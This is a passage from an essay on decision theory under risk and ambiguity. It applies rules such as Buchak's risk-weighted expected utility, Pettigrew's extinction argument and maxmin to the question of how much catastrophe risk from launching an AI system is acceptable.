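A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Most of us already do this in daily life, for example when we go for a walk without considering the chance of being hit by a meteorite.

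Ignoring small probabilities is difficult to justify because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and engineers list 100,000 distinct ways this could happen, each with a chance of one in ten million. Someone who ignores any probability below one in a million would ignore all 100,000 and conclude that the system is safe, even though they would have counted the 1% risk if it had been listed as a single outcome.

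Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes. With a threshold of one in a million, people ignore the worst millionth and the best millionth of the distribution, except to break ties. They can no longer ignore a catastrophe by splitting it into many unlikely versions, since all 100,000 ways of killing everyone are ranked together at the bottom and their probabilities add up to 1%.

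The repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A chance just above the threshold can also outweigh any sure good if the possible outcome is good enough, so the rule permits long shots that are hardly more reasonable than those it excludes. Nobody has a convincing argument for setting the threshold at one in a million rather than one in a billion.

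Petra Kosonen has examined whether ignoring small probabilities would free us from concern for the distant future. According to a summary of her working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, ignoring them protects people from the most notorious cases, but she doesn't accept that it defeats the argument for caring about the far future. Much depends on whether the tiny probability is the chance of catastrophe, the chance that humanity would otherwise have a vast future, or the chance that one person's action makes any difference. These can differ by many orders of magnitude, and someone who ignores the last may have no reason to ignore the others.

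### Uncertainty about everything else

Russell describes another approach, from Christian Tarsney, whose only rule is that people must not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. As long as people follow this rule, they may choose as they like, so neither fanatics nor cautious people make a mistake.

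Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes this stricter than it sounds. Compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. Considered alone, neither option dominates, since the sure option is far more likely to save at least one life, but only the long shot could save more. The total value of the world, however, also includes everything we don't affect. Suppose our estimate of that background value is off by two million lives on average, in either direction, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. The small chance of saving ten million lives then raises the probability of reaching any given total by more than saving one life for certain does. The long shot now dominates, so even people who dislike long shots have to take it. If the average error is only 100,000 lives, the long shot doesn't dominate and they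 may refuse it.

In this example, the background uncertainty has to be larger than the sure good divided by the small probability. That is easy to imagine for a chance of one in a million, but a chance of one in 10^24 requires uncertainty about the equivalent of more than 10^24 lives for each life we could save for certain. Tarsney thinks actual choices between reducing existential risk and safer kinds of charity are close to the borderline. The argument also requires the background to be independent of the gamble, which is doubtful if our greatest uncertainty is about what makes any life good, since this affects both.

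There may be a worse difficulty for everyone who multiplies probabilities by astronomical values. In some gambles the expected value doesn't exist. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, uses the Pasadena game, in which the player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives alternating gains and losses that grow with the number of tosses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

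1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The series adds up to about 0.69 in this order. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so we can get any total by adding the same terms in a different order, and no order is the right one.

If there is any chance that the future contains such a game, the expected value of the future is also undefined. Wilkinson sees some force in the objection that we know nobody will ever play it, so he offers a second argument, based on how civilisations might multiply once our evidence about the future runs out. If he is right, then for someone who adds up all future value and relies on expected value alone, no available action is better than any other, so launching a dangerous system would be neither better nor worse than keeping it switched off.

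Nobody should accept that conclusion. Wilkinson suggests extending expected value theory so that it can compare such futures, but his extension makes the distant future matter even more. People could instead adopt a rule with the right kind of risk aversion, which keeps extreme outcomes from dominating the sum. His paper contains an argument for risk aversion that doesn't depend on anybody disliking risk. At the very least, a precise-looking expected value for the next billion years depends on a choice of method that the evidence can't settle.

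### Is worry about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Bostrom described "Pascal's mugging" in a 2009 paper. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you assign, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Wilkinson calls the paper a compelling reductio of fanatical reasoning about one's own good. Sceptics sometimes describe worry about AI in similar terms, as a far-fetched story that persuades people because the threat is so large.

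The comparison fails for anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is a few percent. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median answers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but someone who thinks so disagrees about the evidence and doesn't need a theory of tiny probabilities. No sensible threshold for ignoring risks is anywhere near 5%. A government or company deciding whether to launch a system faces that full probability.

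Pascal's mugging is a better comparison for someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion and still wants to halt all AI development because 10^38 lives are at stake. The comparison also applies to a company that asks the public to accept a 50% chance of extinction because success might fill the galaxies with happy people. Like the mugger, the company is relying on the promise of an enormous payoff.

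Individual contributions are different because one person rarely changes the overall risk by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 billion of safety research would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that each dollar has the same effect. A $1,000 donation would then lower it by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation, compared with half a life if the money buys bednets at Wilkinson's price of $2,000 per life. If the research is a hundred times less effective, the donation saves 0.08 lives in expectation and bednets are better. Depending on how well the research works, it can therefore be the better choice even if future generations count for nothing.

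The donor still has a 99.9999999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Russell points to a much more extreme case, in which lowering existential risk by one part in 10^24 would, on Bostrom's most conservative figures, be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Someone could reasonably reject that trade and still give the $1,000, since a one-in-a-billion chance is a quadrillion times larger than a chance of one in 10^24.

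If every donor ignored one-in-a-billion chances, nobody would give. Yet a million people giving $1,000 each would fund the whole programme and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth eight million lives in expectation. Voters in a large election are in a similar position. This is a good reason to judge small contributions as part of what a group does, but only where enough other people are likely to contribute.

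The donor also has to consider whether the money might do harm, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Suppose the research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by the stated amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit of the $1,000 then falls from eight lives to 1.6. If the chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero, and no experiment could show whether 60/40 or 50/50 is closer to the truth.

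## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

People can refuse the 51% double-or-nothing bet on the future without disputing its values or probabilities, because they think the worst outcome should get more weight than its probability alone would give it. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is an exact rule for people with this attitude. Applying it can halve the risk they should accept from a powerful AI system. It also leads to an argument that people who fear very bad futures should prefer human extinction to human survival.

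### Why curvature isn't enough

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain either choice only by assuming that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true for Alice but not for Bob.

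You can't detect the mistake from a single choice, because a curved utility function fits both of them. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility function fits. Suppose you hold one of the 100 tickets in a lottery and can choose how the lottery pays. You choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
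| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose A over B because a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is much larger. They also choose D over C because D makes them millionaires for certain.

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. For anyone who prefers A to B, 10% of the utility of $5 million must then be more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, while for anyone who prefers D to C, it must be less. No utilities satisfy both conditions, however sharply the utility curve bends.

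People could have the same pattern of attitudes towards AI. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of doubling the value of the future, a 1% chance of killing everyone and an 89% chance of changing nothing. Someone might refuse it while the world is safe, as in the choice of D over C. Now suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth in exactly the 89 cases out of 100 where the system would change nothing. The same person might accept the system, as in the choice of A over B, because the world will probably end anyway.

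### The risk-weighted rule

Let a gamble have utility w if it goes badly and b if it goes well, and let q be the chance that it goes well. Its expected utility is w + q × (b − w), which is the worse utility plus the possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak replaces that probability with a function of it:

**w + r(q) × (b − w).**

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so Bob's coin toss is worth $25 to him. Under this r, the value of a gamble is what you would get on average if you played it twice and kept the worse result.

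With more than two outcomes, you start with the utility of the worst one. For each step up to a better outcome, you add the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. An outcome's weight therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

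In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) recovers both Allais preferences using utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the function r(x) = x², where x is the probability of getting at least a given utility. Gamble A, a 10% chance of utility 2, is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. Gamble B, an 11% chance of utility 1, is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, so A is better. Gamble C, which has an 89% chance of utility 1, a 10% chance of utility 2 and a 1% chance of utility 0, is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Gamble D, which gives utility 1 for certain, is worth 1, so D is better than C.

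Buchak thinks expected utility leaves out one of the judgements people have to make, which is how much risk of something worse they are willing to accept for a chance of something better. Two people can agree on how valuable and how likely each outcome is and still disagree about this.

### How much risk the rule allows

Suppose again that success is worth 1.1, the baseline 1 and extinction 0, and let p be the chance of extinction. Launching has a higher expected value than the baseline only if p is below 9.1%, as before. With r(x) = x², launching is worth (1 − p)² × 1.1, which exceeds 1 only if p is below about 4.7%.

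The table gives the limits for other risk functions and for larger benefits. To help readers find the row that fits them, the second column gives the certain sum that a person with each risk function would consider as good as a coin toss for $100 or nothing, assuming that, like Bob, they value the second $50 as much as the first.

| Risk function | Coin toss for $100 is worth | Limit at B = 1.1 | Limit at B = 2 | Limit at B = 35 |
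| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x (expected value) | $50 | 9.1% | 50% | 97.1% |
| x^1.5 | $35 | 6.2% | 37.0% | 90.7% |
| x² | $25 | 4.7% | 29.3% | 83.1% |
| x³ | $12.50 | 3.1% | 20.6% | 69.4% |
| x^10 | $0.10 | 0.9% | 6.7% | 29.9% |

When the risk is small, doubling the exponent roughly halves the limit. Even someone who would sell the coin toss for ten cents should accept a 0.9% chance of extinction in return for a future that is 10% better. The limit would fall to one in a million only with an exponent of about 95,000, and someone that cautious would sell a 99.99% chance of $1 million for about $70. So this kind of caution can't by itself explain limits far below one in a million. People who defend such limits need another reason, such as the possibility that losing control could be much worse than extinction.

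The rule also better explains why people refuse small bets. Curvature alone explains the earlier refusal of a fair coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 only if γ is about 90. A risk function of about x^1.07 is enough to explain it, and lowers the limit at B = 1.1 only from 9.1% to 8.5%.

A person can have both attitudes at once. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the limit is 4.9%, and it falls to about 2.5% if the person also uses r(x) = x².

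### When the baseline is dangerous too

So far the baseline has been safe. Suppose instead that without the system there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from other causes, and that a successful launch would remove it. The baseline's expected value is then 0.95, and the highest risk that an expected-value maximizer should accept rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. For the cautious person with r(x) = x², the baseline is worth only 0.95² = 0.9025, so the limit doubles from 4.7% to 9.4%.

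Caution can even favour a launch that has lower expected value than not launching. Suppose the baseline has a 10% chance of catastrophe. A proposed AI system would guard against wars and pandemics, lowering the total risk to 8%, but it would also restrict people's freedom and make life 3% worse. Its expected value is 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.892, slightly below the baseline's 0.9. With r(x) = x², the launch is worth 0.821 and the baseline 0.81, so the cautious person should launch. This kind of caution favours making the worst outcome less likely, and leaving things as they are may not do that.

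### An argument for hastening extinction

The rule has a much stranger consequence when some outcomes are worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) compares an imaginary charity that works to prevent extinction with one that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future has for someone with r(x) = x^1.5.

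| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A mediocre or shorter happy future | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By expected value, preventing extinction is clearly better, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of happy life. But after the weighting, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Raising the chance of extinction makes both futures less likely in the same proportion, so it is an improvement by this person's weighting. The attitude x^1.5 is moderate, since someone who holds it values a coin toss for $100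 at $35.

Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision rule picks out when people apply it to what is morally good.
2. The correct rule is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. People should use their own reasonable probabilities and attitudes to risk, but morality determines how good each outcome is.
4. Given our evidence, hastening extinction then comes out best for anyone who is moderately risk-averse.

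A second version of the argument replaces the chooser's own attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. Pettigrew adapts this from Buchak's view that we should lean towards caution when choosing for others. Since most people are risk-averse, on this version even a chooser with no special dislike of risk would have to prefer extinction.

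Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude overall and hopes only to make people think more carefully about the role of risk in moral choices. One could equally read the argument as refuting its second premise, because most people would think it insane to end humanity over a one-in-ten-million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one is a hundred times as likely. But expected-value reasoning also leads to bizarre conclusions when the stakes are astronomical, so this reaction doesn't settle which rule is better.

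The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. The function x^1.5 gives very little weight to small chances of good outcomes, so it divides the weight of the happy future by more than 300 while raising the weight of the miserable future by only half. If the happy future remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, preventing extinction is better whenever the happy future's chance is above roughly 1 in 10,000. If the happy future has a 10% chance, the miserable one must have a chance of about 3% before hastening extinction is better.

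Pettigrew also finds that the preference for extinction holds whatever the probability of extinction. But it can disappear if art, science and other achievements make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With x^1.5, the preference holds as long as these achievements make the happy future no more than two and a half times as good. With x^1.6, it holds even if they make the happy future eight times as good.

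Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that there are ways to avoid a miserable future other than extinction, such as working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever your attitude to risk.

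Extinction would also be hard to bring about peacefully, since a few people having children would be enough to prevent it. The realistic ways of hastening it involve wars, climate disaster or dangerous technology, which would also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without killing everyone. Someone who fears very bad futures therefore has little reason to welcome a risky AI launch as a route to extinction.

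The second version of Pettigrew's argument has a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone choosing when to have a child. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Judged by the attitude of whichever child is born, the parent should have had the other, because a cautious person would choose the certain satisfactory life and a person who loves risk would choose the gamble.

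### Fear of making no difference

A donor could be cautious about the state of the world or about the effect of their own donation. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy, separates these attitudes. People who want to avoid the worst give extra weight to the worst states of the world. People with difference-making risk aversion dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. They might prefer a 99% chance of saving ten lives to a 1% chance of saving 1,200, although the expected numbers are 9.9 and 12. (Duffy treats ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds, as a third kind.)

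The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices. The earlier donor's $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which saves eight lives in expectation. Suppose the overall risk of extinction is 5% and r(x) = x². If the donor applies the rule to the state of the world, the donation is worth about as much as saving 15 lives. If they apply it to the difference they make, a one-in-a-billion chance counts as one in 10^18, and the donation is worth less than a hundred-millionth of a life, so bednets are a far better use of the money.

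The gap is wider if the research might backfire. With a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the donation saves 1.6 lives in expectation. It is worth about three lives if the rule is applied to the state of the world, but is as bad as losing about six lives if the rule is applied to the difference the donation makes. This is because the small chance of causing extinction then gets double weight, while the small chance of preventing it gets almost none.

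Rethink Priorities modelled such choices with more detailed estimates, comparing projects to reduce existential and other catastrophic risks with work on global health and animal welfare. The table gives some of the results for moderate risk aversion. The scores are powers of ten per $1,000, so 3 means a value of at least 1,000 units and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column. Two columns measure aversion to making no difference. One gives outcomes extra weight according to their rank, as in Buchak's rule, and the other according to how bad they are.

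| Where the money goes | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference (rank) | Making a difference (size) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky catastrophe project, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer catastrophe project, same duration | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Risky catastrophe project, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer catastrophe project, same duration | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
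| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People who want to avoid the worst should still support the catastrophe projects with long-lasting effects, but people who fear making no difference should support none of the four at this level of caution. Even a little caution is enough for the second group to reject them. For example, suppose they would give up saving ten people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, where expected value requires 1%. Under the rank-based model, they should then reject every catastrophe project that Duffy considered.

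In another model, donors value lowering the risk itself, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. They also give extra weight to pessimistic estimates of what they achieve. In this model, the safer projects remain worthwhile even when donors are very cautious, but the risky ones become worse than doing nothing. Duffy warns that many of the inputs are guesses. The model also leaves out futures full of suffering, which Pettigrew's argument depends on.

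Fear of making no difference is understandable in a donor, but for a group it is as poor a guide as ignoring one-in-a-billion chances.

Risk aversion about the difference one makes also distorts the decision to launch an AI system. Suppose the baseline again has a 5% chance of catastrophe, independent of whether the launch would fail. Someone who applies r(x) = x² to the state of the world should accept a launch risk of up to 9.4%. Someone who applies it to the difference the launch makes should accept only about 5.0%, almost as little as if the baseline were safe. This second person gives great weight to destroying a world that would have survived and very little to rescuing a doomed one, and so favours the status quo even when it is dangerous.

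### The dispute over independence

The main theoretical objection to Buchak's rule is that it violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this principle, the choice between two options should not depend on cases in which they give the same result. In the Allais lottery, A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

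A strong argument supports the principle. You hold only one ticket. If it is number 50, your choice makes no difference, and if it is number 5, it is hard to see why the payment on number 50 should matter. Buchak replies that the other tickets affect the gamble as a whole. Option D guarantees a million dollars, while neither A nor B guarantees anything, so people who care about a guaranteed minimum have to look at all the tickets together.

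A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three responses to the Allais paradox: give up expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. On the third response, winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. This is plausible for lotteries but less so for extinction, since nobody would be left to regret the choice.

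Pettigrew found a more general way to redescribe the outcomes, so that anyone who follows Buchak's rule also maximises expected utility. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the new utilities no longer measure anything recognisable. She works through one of Pettigrew's examples, in which outcomes with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 get new utilities of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest number.

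Pettigrew also argues that Buchak's rule gives poor estimates of what gambles are worth. Consider two bets, one paying 100 if a coin lands heads and the other paying 100 if it lands tails. Each is worth 50 under expected utility and 25 under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x². However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first pair of estimates and 6,250 for the second. Buchak points out that this is a flaw in a set of estimates and doesn't show that anyone would choose an option that is worse in every case. Someone who values a guaranteed minimum isn't trying to predict the result.

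People's stated reasons give Buchak some support. She cites two experiments from 1968 in which about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices. In one experiment 80% of subjects, and in the other 50%, judged the reasoning behind those choices more logical than the reasoning for expected utility. Other studies found that people keep these preferences after hearing the case against them. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that such people overvalue losses relative to what they see as the status quo, which both he and Buchak consider irrational. In a small study with health outcomes, seven people with Allais-like preferences explained both of their choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three gave a mixture. This shows that some people reason as Buchak describes, but it can't show that their reasoning is correct.

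### Sequences of choices

Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people who violate the principle can end up with a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy would have been better in every possible case. An AI laboratory could face this problem. Suppose its new design has an 89% chance of being useless, which would leave the future at a value of 1. If the design works, launching it has a 10/11 chance of doubling the value of the future and a 1/11 chance of killing everyone.

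With r(x) = x², a plan to launch if the design works is worth 0.9901, the same as option C, so the laboratory should resolve now not to launch. If the design then works, the laboratory faces a choice between a certain 1 and a 10/11 chance of 2. That chance is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so under the same rule the laboratory should now launch, at a 9.1% risk of extinction.

Suppose people see this coming and can pass a binding ban on the launch that would reduce the future's value by 0.5%. The ban leaves them with 0.995, which is better than 0.9901, so they should pass it. But if they skipped the ban and simply didn't launch, they would have 1 in every case, so by their own values the ban gives up 0.5% for no benefit.

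Buchak has defended two ways of dealing with such sequences. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and picks the best first step in light of them. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. Briggs argues that sophisticated choice doesn't solve the problem, and in this example the sophisticated chooser pays for the ban. The resolute chooser avoids the loss, but only by refusing to launch when their own rule, applied again at that point, favours launching. That is a lot to expect of a company with investors and competitors. A ban may be sensible anyway if other people will be in charge when the design is ready.

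Joyce tries to show that Buchak's rule can make someone turn down free money. In the example, Jacob has the risk function r(x) = x² and values money in proportion to its amount. One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with a 30% chance. A second offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Jacob values the bet at only 9 cents, so he won't buy it, and he wants at least 51 cents to take the other side, so he won't sell it. Accepting both offers would have earned him 40 cents whatever happened.

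Buchak replies that Jacob should look ahead. If he knows that both offers are coming, the package is a certain gain and he should accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, declining the first is no more irrational than missing any other opportunity he couldn't have foreseen. This is a good answer to Joyce, but it doesn't remove the conflict in the laboratory example, where people foresee everything. The result in *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) is similarly limited. It allows people to use the family of rules that includes Buchak's consistently, working backwards from the last decision, only if they depart from expected utility at no more than one stage.

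The rule also matters less in ordinary life for someone who looks ahead. With r(x) = x², a single coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 is worth −$25, so Jacob should refuse it. A package of a hundred such tosses is worth about $4,150, because the wins and losses mostly even out. Someone who considers their small gambles together should choose almost as if they were maximizing expected value. A risk of extinction can't even out this way, because a single loss ends the series, so the choice of rule matters far more for launching an AI system than for ordinary bets.

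Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another strange result. Two planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias. With r(x) = x², this gamble is slightly worse than extinction for either planet. People on one planet can end their civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. If a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, ending their civilisation now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. So they shouldn't wait, even though waiting might let them stop a second gamble they consider unacceptable.

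### Combining separate estimates

Buchak's rule is also harder to apply. With expected utility, one team can work out how bad loss of control would be, another can estimate its probability, and a third can multiply the two. With Buchak's rule, the weight of each outcome depends on all the others, so no part of the gamble has a fixed value. Buchak accepts that people need to know more before they can decide, but she considers this a merit because the rule takes account of every possible final outcome.

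The difference can be large. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that success is worth 2, and that loss of control has a 50% chance of leading to extinction (0), a 40% chance of leading to a diminished survival (0.5) and a 10% chance of leading to something horrible (−10). By expected value, the break-even probability of losing control is about 36%. With r(x) = x² applied to the full list of outcomes, it is 19%. But if one team first uses the rule to value loss of control by itself, it gets −1.82. If a second team then applies the rule to the launch decision using that value, the break-even probability falls to 14%, because the extra caution has been applied twice.

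## When the probability itself is uncertain

Buchak's rule changes how much weight a probability gets, but like expected value, it requires a definite probability. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI range from nearly zero to 99%. People can average these figures or treat the disagreement itself as a reason for caution. Decision theorists have formalized the second attitude in rules that can reverse a decision to launch.

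### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. The first may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the second holds exactly 50. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather bet on the second urn than the first, whichever the colour. No probabilities fit these choices, because if red has less than an even chance in the first urn, black must have more than an even chance.

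Another of his urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black" but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet you choose, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, as the Allais choices do. Here the reason is that people pick the bet whose odds they know. (In some experiments with losses instead of prizes, most people prefer the unknown odds.)

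Ellsberg called what makes people uneasy about the other bets "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type and reliability of their information, and on whether it all points the same way. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when people have plenty of information, if the experts disagree. These choices break Leonard Savage's axioms, but Savage made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him, and after thinking it over he wanted to keep those choices.

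Even common events can have ambiguous probabilities. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The answers range from 25% to 53%, even though researchers can learn from large numbers of similar patients. Anyone estimating the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system has no earlier cases to learn from.

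### What averaging does

Suppose you think it equally likely that launching a system has a 0.01% or a 20% chance of causing extinction. Under expected-value reasoning, only the average matters, so your situation is equivalent to one with a known risk of about 10%. If success is worth 1.2, the baseline 1, and extinction 0, launching is worth about 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Expected-value reasoning therefore favors launching, and would do so for any average risk below the break-even probability of 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%.

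Nearly all of the 10% average comes from the higher estimate. The average would hardly change if the optimists lowered their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, but it would double, and the decision would change, if the pessimists raised theirs to 40%.

Some forecasters combine estimates with a geometric mean instead, which for two figures is the square root of their product. Here that gives 0.45%. If a success is worth only 1.05, the break-even probability is 4.8%, so launching is worthwhile if you use the geometric mean but not if you use the ordinary average. The geometric mean may be a good summary of a panel's forecasts, but if you believe each figure has a one-half chance of being right, the laws of probability require the ordinary average.

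The average probability is enough to decide only when there is a single launch and no chance to learn more beforehand. If people launch ten systems in a row at a known risk of 10% each, they have a 35% chance of surviving them all. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% every time or 20% every time, the chance is 55%, because they almost certainly survive if the lower risk is the true one. Disagreement also makes research more valuable. In the example with B = 1.2, finding out which estimate is right before deciding would be worth 2% of the baseline.

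### Judging a plan by its worst estimate

The best-known rule for people who dislike ambiguity is maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). You start with the set of probabilities you can't rule out. For each plan, you work out the expected utility under every probability in the set and keep only the lowest result. Then you choose the plan whose lowest result is highest.

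The rule fits Ellsberg's choices. A bet on red wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black might never win. "Black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time.

In the launch example, launching has an expected utility of about 1.2 if the risk is 0.01% and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 if it is 20%. Under the worst-case rule, you should refuse to launch, because 0.96 is less than the baseline's 1. With the same evidence and benefits, the average favours launching.

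One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concerns hedging. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the urn with the unknown mixture. If a fair coin toss after the draw decides which colour wins, your chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever is in the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that you like this bet at least as much as either of the others. Under expected utility, all three are worth the same.

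Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a gentler rule. You give each candidate probability a weight μ, which measures how strongly you believe it. You then work out the plan's expected utility (EU) under each one, apply a function φ to every result, and average them using the weights:

**V = μ₁ × φ(EU₁) + μ₂ × φ(EU₂) + …**

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using the average probability. If φ is concave, the low results count for more, much as γ makes losses of wealth count for more than equal gains. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where α measures how much you dislike ambiguity. As α goes to infinity, the rule approaches maxmin.

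The table gives the certain value that would be as good as launching, with success still worth 1.2. Launching is the better choice if that value is above 1.

| Dislike of ambiguity (α) | Half your belief on 20% | A tenth of your belief on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain average) | 1.080 | 1.176 |
| 5 | 1.046 | 1.158 |
| 10 | 1.021 | 1.131 |
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.087 |
| 50 | 0.974 | 1.006 |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | 0.960 | 0.960 |

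An α of 17 represents a strong dislike of ambiguity. If two equally credible experts disagreed about whether a plan would make the future 10% better or 10% worse, someone with this α would give up 6% of the future's value to avoid the plan. So people with a moderate dislike of ambiguity should still launch in this example. Maxmin is more extreme, as the right-hand column shows. If you give the 20% estimate only a tenth of your belief, you should launch even at α = 50, but maxmin's recommendation stays the same because it doesn't depend on how much you believe each estimate.

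Ellsberg's own compromise is a weighted average of a plan's expected value under your best estimate and its lowest credible expected value. The more confident you are in your best estimate, the more weight it gets. Under this rule, you should go ahead in the launch example if that weight is more than a third.

### Which estimates to admit

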